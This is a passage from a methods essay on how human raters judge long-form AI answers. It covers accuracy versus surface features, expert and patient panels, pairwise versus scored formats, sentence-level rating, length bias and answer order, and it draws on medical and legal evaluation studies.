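To see what else influenced the choices, the researchers tested how well different groups of features predicted the winner. They used a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features predict no better than a coin toss and rises towards 1 as the predictions improve. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. Whether an answer refused to help or told the patient to seek care had almost no effect. The pattern varied by specialty. In urology, the group with length, clarity and completeness was about twice as predictive as accuracy and harmlessness.

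Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that they explain slightly more than safety does. But completeness hardly belongs in that group, because leaving out a warning sign makes an answer incomplete and may also make it dangerous. The two groups also overlap heavily, since their separate values add up to well over 0.731. Clinicians who consider an answer accurate usually also consider it clear and complete, and we can't tell from these data which opinion they formed first.

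The study's comparison of whole models is weaker evidence. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, got a negative harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the models did not all answer the same cases. Only some received images such as heart tracings, which proved especially hard, and specialists often chose which models to test. A model could therefore have a high failure rate because it got harder cases.

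The article also reports a correlation of -0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures it lists for twelve models give a correlation close to zero. The pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of unequal cases because each clinician judged two answers to the same question.

### Why the findings differ

Raters can only penalise errors they notice, and their opportunity to notice errors varied widely between studies. Kamoda and colleagues showed crowdworkers ten relevant web pages next to the answers, and the crowdworkers took 13 to 14 minutes on average to judge a set of four answers. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and the experts in their study spent about two minutes on each comparison.

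Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors raters miss. They instructed models to write in different tones, had crowdworkers mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers found factual errors in 7.1% of the answers written in a cautious tone, while the researchers found them in 12.5%. For answers written in an authoritative tone, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone apparently still made them less likely to find a mistake. Errors that raters miss this often will have little effect on an overall verdict.

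The wording of the task matters too. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including summaries and how-to guides. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Kamoda and colleagues found nearly the reverse, though their data contained few refusals because they had removed questions that ChatGPT declined to answer.

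The group that marked errors also gave overall scores, which were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the other group's scores were. Using a checklist therefore changes the verdict as well as helping to explain it. This effect probably accounts for part of the strong link between factuality and acceptability in Kamoda and colleagues' data, and perhaps for the clinicians' consistency.

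An overall impression can also affect judgements of separate qualities, which is known as the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the effect to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Hosking and colleagues found signs of it when they showed raters some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the question, yet the crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them.

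Wu and Aji found a similar pattern. When their experts rated accuracy by itself, they gave a 100-word answer 1180 and a 50-word answer only 1040, although both were correct. The long answer with one minor error still scored higher than the short correct one, but by 50 points instead of the 108 in the overall ratings. Separate ratings helped the crowdworkers even less. They still rated an answer with several major errors (1030) as more accurate than a short correct one (963). Asking about accuracy separately is worthwhile, but it can't replace checking the facts.

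A criterion can only decide a comparison if the answers differ on it. The answers Kamoda and colleagues collected differed a lot in factuality, averaging about 1.8 for Reddit and 2.5 for ChatGPT. But two strong models may both get the facts right, and the rater then has to choose on some other basis. This may be one reason why the clinicians in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentioned detail more often than accuracy when they explained their choices. It doesn't follow that they would accept an error in exchange for more detail.

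MedArena also shows that one surface feature can easily be mistaken for another. The answers that clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Once the researchers accounted for formatting and for which models had written the answers, length was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the choice, but bold text was.

### When an overall verdict is useful

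An overall verdict is the right measure of what people prefer. It is also useful for choosing between two answers that have both passed a check for serious errors, because the remaining differences are matters of preference. It can also reflect faults that the criteria left out.

Winning a comparison is poor evidence that an answer is accurate or safe. Researchers who want a single ranking can let the criteria override the verdict, as Elhassan and colleagues did. They reversed a clinician's vote if the clinician had scored the losing answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness, and several models changed places when they recalculated the ranking. This method can't handle a pair in which both answers are dangerous, because one of them can still win. Researchers can avoid that problem by applying a limit to each answer separately, such as the rule that one serious error puts an answer in the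 lowest category for accuracy.

Another option is to calculate the overall score from the criterion ratings. This makes the trade-offs visible, but a weighted sum always lets strengths elsewhere offset an error, as they did for Answer A. The precise weights may not matter much. When Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings instead of human ones, equal weights predicted human acceptability about as well as the fitted weights. However, equal weights did worse by 3 to 5 percentage points on two older sets of human preferences.

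Researchers who collect both kinds of judgement have to decide who gives the overall one. Raters who have just checked an answer for errors will give a better-informed verdict, which is useful when deciding whether to release a medical chatbot. To learn what somebody who hasn't used a checklist thinks of an answer, researchers need a separate group of raters who never see the criteria. If few experts are available, the same people usually have to do both jobs. They can record an overall impression first, then check the criteria and say whether they want to change their verdict. If a rater switches from Answer A to Answer B after looking up the altitude rule, the researchers should keep both choices, because the switch shows that the error was easy to miss.

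## Choosing raters who can judge the content

Most people can judge whether an answer is clear to them, but a rater needs knowledge of the subject or a reliable source to judge whether it is correct or leaves out something important. Experts cost more than other raters, are harder to find, and often know far more than the people who will read the answers. Researchers therefore have to decide which judgements need an expert and how closely the expert's knowledge must match the question.

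### What experts look for

Xu and colleagues were the first to study closely how experts judge long answers. They used Upwork, a freelancing website, to hire 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in one of the seven fields. The experts made 260 judgements of 140 pairs of answers. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and earned them $3.25, so the whole set cost $845.

The researchers wanted three experts per field but managed this only in biology and history. Physics and economics had two each, and chemistry, law and technology had one each. Some single-field results are therefore fragile. In law, the model won 90% of its comparisons with human answers, but that was one person's opinion of ten pairs. In history, three experts judged 15 pairs and chose the model's answer only 24.4% of the time.

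To find out what the experts cared about, the researchers randomly sampled 50 of their written justifications and noted which qualities each one mentioned and which decided the choice. They did the same for 50 justifications that crowdworkers had written about WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' choices depended more than the experts' did on conciseness and on whether an answer gave specific details. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

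These counts probably exaggerate the difference between the groups. The crowdworkers judged different questions, with answers from a different model, so they may have had fewer errors to find. The experts' justifications were also nearly four times as long, averaging 174 words compared with 46. The experts had instructions to comment on factual errors, unanswered parts of the question and irrelevant information where these applied, which makes such comments more likely. A difference between 12 and 6 in samples of 50 could also easily arise by chance.

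The crowdworkers' fact-checking is better evidence that expertise matters. They mostly compared an answer's statements with the documents that WebGPT had retrieved. One of them marked down an answer for calling pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest kind, because the sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds. This check is sensible and requires no training in chemistry, but it can't show that a source is wrong and is unlikely to reveal information missing from both the answer and its sources.

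The experts compared answers from GPT-3, which was much weaker than current models. Someone with a bachelor's degree could find many of its errors, but finding those in a current model's answer may take more specialised knowledge.

### How close the expertise must be

A professional title does not guarantee that a rater knows enough to judge a particular answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians rated answers to general medical questions. Most were residents, doctors still training in a specialty, and the group's fields included radiology and anaesthetics. They could probably recognise dangerous advice on most subjects, but a radiologist may not notice that an answer about eczema leaves out a recent treatment.

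In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI tested whether it matters how well experts know the exact topic. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to judge long research reports with citations that systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity had written to answer a question.

In the "near-expert" condition, four computer scientists each judged reports on five existing questions they had marked as within or near their own area. In the "deep-expert" condition, those four and a fifth person each wrote five questions about a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports on those. Because the raters were mostly the same, the labels describe how well they knew each set of questions.

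For each question, the expert read three reports, flagged irrelevant passages, rated how much of the expected content each report covered (its recall) and checked some of the citations. The expert then ranked the three reports by overall preference. The researchers converted these judgements into pairwise comparisons and compared them with the scores of a model judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. The table shows how often the expert and the model judge agreed on which report in a pair was better, or agreed that the two were tied.

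| Expert's judgement | Model judge's score | Near-expert (60 pairs) | Deep-expert (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Recall | Recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Overall preference | Relevance | 31.7% | 22.7% |
| Overall preference | Recall | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Overall preference | Average of all criteria | 65.0% | 57.3% |

There is only thin evidence for Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that close expertise makes the most difference to relevance, where agreement rose by 11 points. With so few pairs, the gap could be chance. The conditions also differed in their questions and in one of the systems. Elicit, whose reports had caused unusual disagreement between people and the model judge, was missing from the deep-expert condition. Rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relationship, did not improve for relevance (0.26 for near-experts and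 0.23 for deep experts). For recall it fell from 0.49 to 0.21, although percentage agreement on recall hardly changed.

It is also unclear whether more agreement is a good sign, because the study had only the model judge to compare raters with, not an answer key. If experts notice omissions in their own topic that the model judge misses, their better judgement will lower the agreement. The weaker correlation for recall would fit that explanation.

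The experts' overall preferences matched the model judge's scores for relevance or recall in less than a third of pairs, partly because the researchers counted a tie against a win as disagreement. The model judge may also have scored poorly, or the experts may have cared about other things. When the researchers compared each expert's rankings with that expert's ratings, they found that the experts had different priorities. One expert's rankings followed relevance and recall most closely, while another's followed relevance and how fully the citations supported the claims. If one of these experts left the panel, the preferred system might change even if every report stayed the same.

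In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the model judge had disagreed about, along with the model's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own judgement, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own judgement only 15% to 17% of the time, both on questions they had written themselves and on questions near their field. They switched to the model's judgement significantly more often on questions near their field, and tended to call the difference subjective on questions they had written.

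The near-experts may have learned something true from the model's reasoning or been persuaded of something false. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities because nobody established which side was right. It is safest to have raters record their own judgement before they see reasoning from a model or a colleague.

### Experts and intended readers judging the same answers

Someone who knows a topic well may not notice when an answer assumes too much knowledge. In three recent medical studies, experts and lay people rated the same or nearly the same answers.

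Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. A panel of three oncologists judged both sets of answers, as did 20 cancer patients, who each rated a tenth of them. For messages about treatment decisions, the oncologists considered 97.6% of the chatbot's answers and 96.9% of the physicians' fully complete. The patients rated only 64.7% of the chatbot's answers as at least moderately complete, compared with 88.1% of the physicians'.

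The two panels defined completeness differently. The oncologists looked for omissions that mattered clinically, while the patients judged whether the answer addressed everything the patient had asked. The oncologists also used a three-point scale and the patients a five-point one. Still, the oncologists' ratings alone would have suggested that the chatbot's answers were complete enough for patients. Bai and colleagues suggest that patients may have struggled to find the key information in its long answers.

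The oncologists, in turn, identified mistakes that patients would struggle to see. One patient with a history of breast cancer wrote about persistent back pain, and the chatbot attributed it to a muscle or joint problem. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A reader who did not know that back pain can be a sign of this could easily find the answer clear and complete.

In a German study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated the model more favourably than an expert did. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, had GPT-4o and two specialists answer 200 questions. Another specialist, who did not know who wrote each answer, gave GPT-4o higher marks for overall quality on easy and medium questions but found the two sources similar in accuracy and completeness. The 189 patients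 gave GPT-4o an average of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and the specialists 3.4. The specialists' answers were less than half as long as GPT-4o's, and patients rated them too short.

Patients are not consistently easier or harder to please than experts, so researchers who want to know what patients think have to ask them.

Vedder and colleagues also show how hard it is to test whether patients notice dangerous omissions. The specialist marked one GPT-4o answer as potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. The researchers responsibly had the specialist correct all the faulty answers before patients saw them, so the study couldn't test whether patients would have noticed the omission.

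In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the physicians' ratings clearly separated the three models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The ten lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. This may be a real conflict between thoroughness and clarity, but five physician criteria and three lay criteria give 15 possible correlations for each model, so one or two could appear by chance. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average and mostly students or graduates, so they may have found medical explanations easier than many patients would.

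### Dividing the work

An answer can lack a fact it needs or an explanation its readers need, and different raters notice each problem. An expert is more likely to notice that Answer C, on boiling stream water, lacks the altitude rule, while a camper is more likely to notice that none of the three answers explains what a "rolling boil" is. Both kinds of rater also help in judging irrelevant detail, because an expert can say whether a fact bears on the question and a reader can say whether it made the answer harder to follow.

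| Judgement | Best raters | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| False or overconfident statements | Experts close to the topic | Time to look things up, and a "cannot tell" option |
| Missing essential points | Experts close to the topic | A list of required points, written before they see any answers |
| Irrelevant detail | Experts and intended readers | A description of the person asking |
| Clarity and sufficient context | Intended readers | A prompt such as "What would you still need to know before you did this?" |

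Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found a similar division when they asked experts and lay users to write their own criteria for answers about nutrition and maths teaching. Experts wanted the facts to be right and worried about misconceptions that could harm later learning. Lay users focused on presentation and whether they could use the answer. After reading some answers, experts added criteria in response to errors, while lay users added them in response to gaps.

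Seeing the answers also narrowed what people looked for. Szymanski and colleagues found that the groups' criteria became more alike because everyone began to write about features of those answers. This is another reason to have experts list the required points before seeing any answers. An expert who starts from Answer C may write criteria about the one-minute rule and never think of altitude.

A lay panel is also a poor check on whether a model judge can assess the content. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with a model judge 80% of the time in both dietetics and mental health, significantly more often than subject experts did. When the researchers told the model to judge as an expert would, its agreement with lay users fell to 76% and its agreement with experts rose. High agreement between a model judge and lay users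 may therefore reflect only shared preferences.

Researchers who use both experts and patients as raters should report each group's scores separately, because an average would hide any gap between them. If experts rate an answer 5 for completeness and patients rate it 2, the content is probably there but patients can't find it or understand it.

If a study can include only one group, the choice depends on the decision the study has to inform. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs experts. A developer choosing between short and long versions of answers that have already passed a medical review will learn more from patients. Hwang and colleagues suggest using near-experts to represent general users, arguing that deep experts have unusual expectations. That may be reasonable for research reports read by other scientists, but a computer scientist with a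 doctorate can't represent the general public.

### Screening and pilot rounds

Qualifications are easy to check but are a weak test of whether someone can do the task. Xu and colleagues gave 35 candidates a paid trial of five questions, at $3 each. Only 13 met the standard and were willing to continue, which is why many fields had fewer than three experts. Recruiting a panel of five will therefore probably mean approaching considerably more than five people.

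A good trial includes some answers with known faults, such as the false altitude rule in Answer A or the missing one in Answer C. Even a candidate with an excellent degree may miss both. The researchers should confirm these faults with a source outside the panel. They should also include some sound answers, because a candidate who criticises everything will find every known fault too.

Experts should also say which questions they can judge. Hwang and colleagues asked their experts to mark each question as within, near or outside their expertise, and discarded the questions marked outside. In a separate check of whether citations supported an answer's claims, they let 15 researchers skip material beyond their knowledge, but only when necessary. Otherwise the raters might have skipped the difficult claims and left a sample of easy ones. A study can usefully report how many items its raters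 skip, and which ones.

Lay panels need different screening. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared human and AI writing with the help of 28 expert writers and 131 lay judges. To recruit careful readers, it accepted only lay judges who had been to college, were born in the UK or the USA, and had never had work rejected on the recruitment site. These rules suit a demanding reading task but not tests of health advice, because they exclude many of the people who most need a clear answer. For those tests, it would be better to recruit people with a wide range of education and check their attention with a simple question about the text.

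A pilot round also shows how long the work takes. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and about 90 minutes when they also judged the separate criteria. At 90 minutes each, 20 questions take 30 hours of expert time. If the budget does not cover that, it is better to reduce the number of questions after the pilot than to have tired experts rush through the later ones.

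### When training produces agreement without accuracy

*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of rater training. Three specialists judged 120 answers from six models about a rare disease that damages the optic nerves and spinal cord. They first attended a training session and received a manual that described each criterion, with examples. They then rated all the answers without talking to one another. Their agreement was moderate to good, with an intraclass correlation for single raters of 0.535 to 0.759 depending on the criterion, where 1 means identical scores. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the training.

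Training can also make raters agree on something false. Suppose a manual uses Answer C as its example of a complete answer. The raters may learn to accept any answer that gives the one-minute rule, and they will then agree almost perfectly while overlooking the missing information about altitude every time. This panel would score higher on agreement than an untrained panel in which only one rater knew about altitude.

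*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) tested whether training helped raters tell if a person or a machine had written a text, a task with a known right answer. Of three training methods, only training with examples significantly improved accuracy. Agreement stayed close to chance throughout, and raters were no more accurate where they agreed more. Spotting machine writing is a different skill from judging an answer's content, but the experiment shows that higher agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy.

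Raters who agree on one judgement may also disagree on another. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience nearly always preferred physicians' answers to a chatbot's, but the share of chatbot answers in which each found factual errors ranged from 32.9% to 55.7%.

Researchers can test for false agreement by leaving some answers with known faults out of the training material. Raters judge some of these answers before training and others of similar difficulty afterwards. If they agree more after training but find no more of the faults, the training has made their judgments more alike but no more accurate. It also helps if an expert who did not write the manual reviews its examples.

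How much agreement to aim for depends on the criterion. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal because language is so varied. Experts who disagree about boiling times can check a reference, but two campers who disagree about whether an answer has too much detail may want different things, and training them to agree would hide that from the developer. Raters chosen from the intended readers need to understand the rating form, but an hour of instruction on what makes a good answer would make them less typical of those readers.

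## Designing the comparison

Once researchers have raters, they have to decide what to show them. The same raters can pick a different winner if they read single sentences instead of whole answers, or if they know who wrote the answers.

### Scores or pairs

Only scores can show that both answers to a question are bad, but pairwise comparisons are usually quicker and don't require raters to agree on what a 3 out of 5 means.

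*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring with pairwise choice on the same legal work. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. For each task, they varied their instructions on how deep, precise and complete to be, to produce outputs at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the outputs, switching methods from one task to the next. They scored the three outputs for one task against a detailed marking scheme, then for the next task chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs.

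In the pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the output meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That output received the higher score only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a score.

The time saved by comparing answers instead of scoring them depends on how many sources a study includes. Three answers make three pairs, so at these speeds a rater needs about 6 minutes to compare them and 14 to score them. With six answers, there are 15 pairs and both methods take about 28 minutes, though researchers can shorten the comparison by leaving some pairs out.

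Length also accounts for some of the lawyers' success with pairs, because the outputs meant to be better tended to be longer. To test this, Yang, Chen and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to make them longer than the better ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. If extra length helps both outputs equally, about 66% of the better outputs' original lead over chance was associated with length. That estimate implies that lawyers would choose the weaker output slightly more often than the better one when the weaker one was longer. Some preference for longer outputs may be reasonable, since careful legal work often needs more words to cover exceptions.

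Scores can have some of the advantages of pairs if every rater scores both answers to a question. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), three volunteers scored 50 pairs of short stories from 1 to 5. A model had written one story in each pair from complete instructions and the other from instructions that arrived piece by piece. The volunteers gave identical scores for structure only about a third of the time. But the stories from complete instructions averaged 3.51 for structure, compared with 2.99 for the others, and had the higher average score in 35 of the 50 pairs. A harsh rater lowers both scores in a pair, so the difference between them is preserved. If different raters score the model's answers and the human ones, one harsh rater can change the result.

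### Forced choices and ties

A tie option lets raters say that they see no difference, but some will use it to avoid a hard decision. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with both scores and preferences for the same pairs of answers, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the five-point scale had missed many preferences. In the other pairs, annotators had no consistent preference, and a rater forced to choose would have to go by something minor.

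Raters who must choose between two close answers may well base the choice on something minor, such as length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares model judges with human ratings in several languages. When people called a pair tied but a model judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. Human raters may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to force a choice when the answers are close.

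Singh and colleagues used a five-point scale for a separate set of 30 pairs: A clearly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B clearly better. This is a good compromise because experts can record a weak preference but don't have to choose a side when they have none. A panel judging safety also needs to separate "both acceptable" from "both unacceptable", because a developer would respond to them very differently.

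Researchers should report the number of ties, since the win rate depends on how they count ties. Suppose raters prefer the model's answer in 25 of 100 pairs, prefer the human answer in 15 and call 60 tied. The model's win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win and 62.5% if the researchers leave ties out.

### Whole answers or single sentences

A rater who gives one score to a long answer has to weigh its correct statements against its errors. Rating each sentence separately avoids this, but takes longer and can hide how the sentences work together. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 300 answers to 100 questions from patients who used an online health service. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1.

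Six other physicians, hired through Upwork, rated the answers. They had 3 to 15 years' experience of patient care. Each rated 150 answers, and every answer had three raters. They judged correctness (whether an answer fits current medical knowledge), relevance (whether it addresses the question) and risk disclosure (whether it tells the patient about risks and about reasons to avoid a treatment).

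In the whole-answer format, the physicians rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the answer met each criterion. In the sentence format, they saw the answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence in context. They rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The physicians alternated between the formats in blocks and judged the same answers in both, so they may have remembered some answers.

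Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to three points (agree, neutral, disagree) and measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, a variant suited to fixed categories. They also combined the sentence ratings into a pass or fail for each answer on each criterion. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, but it passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on risk if at least one sentence mentioned a risk.

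| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences | Agreement after combining sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Agreement on correctness probably rose because a physician can check a single claim more easily than a page of claims. The physicians also considered nearly every sentence correct, so they had little to disagree about.

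Relevance is harder to judge one sentence at a time because it depends on the surrounding text. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" for this reason.

Neither format produced good agreement on risk disclosure. Highlighting sentences doesn't help physicians notice missing warnings. Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try checklists of the risks an answer should mention.

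The physicians also re-rated six answers at the end of the study, which gave a rough measure of self-consistency. On correctness, they repeated their earlier rating 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% for sentences. On relevance, they did so 86.1% and 63.9% of the time. Risk disclosure was the only criterion on which they were more consistent with sentences, at 66.7% against 47.2%. Six answers are too few to establish any of these differences, but there is no sign here that the sentence format makes individual raters more consistent on correctness.

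The sentence format took nearly twice as long, an average of 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating 150 answers would take about 19 hours instead of 10, so at the physicians' pay of $25 an hour, each rater would cost roughly $480 instead of $250. The physicians found the sentence format harder to follow and more mentally demanding, though less frustrating, and were no more confident in their ratings.

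Most of the extra time spent rating every sentence may be unnecessary. Ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on all six, and took about as long as whole-answer ratings. For correctness and risk disclosure, the three-sentence ratings also varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the answers did not differ in quality, the average of three independent ratings would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the average of six that include them. Three sentences are nearly enough to compare the average correctness of two sources, but they are a poor way to find dangerous advice. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer recommends a harmful dose, a random sample of three will miss it five times out of eight.

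### Did the physicians lose marks for brevity?

Changing the format also changed which source looked most accurate. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Source of the answers | Average length | Correctness, whole answers | Correctness, by sentence | Relevance, whole answers | Relevance, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
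| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The physicians' answers ranked last for correctness when raters scored whole answers but first when they scored each sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters mistook length and elaboration for correctness, and that judging one sentence at a time prevented this. That mistake would be length bias, a tendency to rate longer answers higher for reasons other than their content.

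On a question about the causes of ringworm, for instance, the physician's answer covers the fungus, the rash, how the infection spreads and the treatment in four sentences. Llama's answer explains how ringworm spreads in a paragraph, then repeats most of the explanation as a bulleted list. A rater could think Llama's answer is more correct, although the physician's contains no obvious error.

The two formats also turn ratings into scores differently, and that alone might produce a gap. One incorrect sentence fails an answer, but this rule can't easily explain the gap because it should lower scores, and the physicians' score rose by 21 points. Scoring could explain the gap if a neutral sentence passes but a neutral rating of a whole answer earns nothing or half a mark. Between 22% and 44% of the ratings of the physicians' whole answers would then have to be neutral, which seems like a lot.

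The published scores may also not follow that rule. If one relevant sentence were enough for a pass, relevance scores should be higher in the sentence format, but they are lower for all three sources. The scores may instead be averages over sentences. Averaging is lenient because an answer with one error in six sentences still gets most of the marks, whereas a rater judging the whole answer might fail it. But with an average of 0.99 over six sentences, at most about 6% of the physicians' answers could contain an incorrect sentence, or 12% if raters were only neutral about those sentences. Even if raters had given zero to all of that 12%, the physicians' score would have fallen only to 0.88. If the scores are averages, the scoring rules therefore explain at most about half of the gap.

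Omissions are a more serious rival explanation. Answer C, which leaves out the altitude rule for boiling water, would get full marks for correctness if scored sentence by sentence. A physician scoring the whole answer might well mark it down for the omission, even though the criterion is correctness. Shorter answers are more likely to have such gaps, so a lower whole-answer score could reflect missing context.

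Length alone also does not explain the two models' scores well. GPT-4's answers were 17% longer than the physicians' and scored 14 points higher when rated as whole answers. Llama's were 37% longer than GPT-4's but scored one point higher. Both models scored near the top of the scale, which may have hidden a further gain, but the pattern suggests that raters responded to omissions or to the models' style at least as much as to length.

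The study shows that a whole-answer correctness score can reflect much more than false statements, but not how much of the difference is due to length bias. Sentence ratings are better for judging factual accuracy, as long as raters check separately for missing context.

### Remedies for length bias

Any correction for length bias can distort a comparison, because longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs. Still, clinicians' preference for longer answers doesn't prove that those answers are better. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, winning answers were longer on average, but longer answers also failed on accuracy about twice as often as shorter ones, perhaps because they came from harder cases.

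Researchers can give every writer, human or model, the same length limit. Bologna and colleagues told the models to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer, but GPT-4's and Llama's answers still averaged 17% and 60% longer than the physicians'. A range, such as 100 to 150 words, would bring typical lengths closer together. But a maximum can force a writer to drop a warning, and a minimum can make a concise physician add padding. The results also apply only to answers of that length, so a panel's ratings of 120-word answers wouldn't cover the 300-word answers that a chatbot normally gives patients.

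**Length as a covariate.** Researchers can leave the answers as they are and estimate how much length affects the choices. A simple model for pairs is:

log-odds that A wins = a + b × log₂(length of A / length of B)

Here, b is the advantage from doubling an answer's length, and a is the preference that remains when both answers are equally long. Suppose a model's answers are always about twice as long as the human ones and win 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If b is 0.6, then a is 0.25, which gives an adjusted win rate of 56%.

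*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a similar adjustment to study language models that judge medical answers. It compared answers to the same question and accounted for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking.

The adjustment treats everything that comes with length as bias. If an answer is longer because it includes the altitude rule, the adjustment removes some of the credit for including it. The adjustment also needs relative length to vary across comparisons. In the invented example, the model's answers are always twice as long, so the comparisons can't separate a from b, and the value of 0.6 would have to come from elsewhere.

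Correcting for a bias toward long answers can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. Some had been trained on data chosen to remove this bias, and they then scored short wrong answers above correct ones. Human raters might overcorrect in a similar way if their instructions warn them too strongly about length.

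**Separate criteria.** Rating irrelevant detail separately gives raters a place to record padding, but length can still affect their other ratings, as Wu and Aji found for accuracy. In *PRIMEAPE*, people judging relevance alone chose the longer answer in 85.6% of comparisons in Hindi, the highest share of any language. The longer answers may have been more relevant, so the figure doesn't measure bias, but it shows that length and relevance can be closely linked even when raters judge only relevance.

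The most direct test of length bias is to show one group of raters an answer and another group a padded copy that makes the same claims. For example, one group could rate the accuracy of Answer C with the sentence "It is always worth taking care with water when you are outdoors", and the other could rate it without that sentence. The sentence adds no information about boiling times, so a higher accuracy rating for the longer version would be good evidence of length bias. A lower overall rating would be harder to interpret, because padding is a fault and raters are right to penalise it. Trimmed copies have the opposite problem, because it is hard to shorten an answer by half without removing anything useful. A few copies can show whether length affects a panel's ratings, but not how much it contributed to the ratings of the original answers.

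The best way to handle differences in answer length depends on what the researchers want to claim. If they are testing a chatbot as people use it, they should leave the answers at their natural lengths, report those lengths and have raters mark irrelevant detail. If they want to know whether a model or a physician gives better information in the same amount of text, setting the same length range for both makes the comparison fairer.

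### The order of the answers

Raters may favour an answer because of its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second answer more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. This could be an order effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomly ordering each pair of answers would have ruled out the explanation based on model strength.

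The effect can be larger when people choose from a list. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) studied Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In August 2009, the sites began shuffling answers with equal scores instead of listing them from oldest to newest. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. Those users could stop reading whenever they liked, so the effect will probably be smaller for a paid expert with two answers to read.

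Scores also depend on what a rater has already seen. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Good items tended to score lower when they came first, and bad items higher, probably because the workers had not yet seen the full range. Having raters practice on a few good and bad answers first would reduce this effect.

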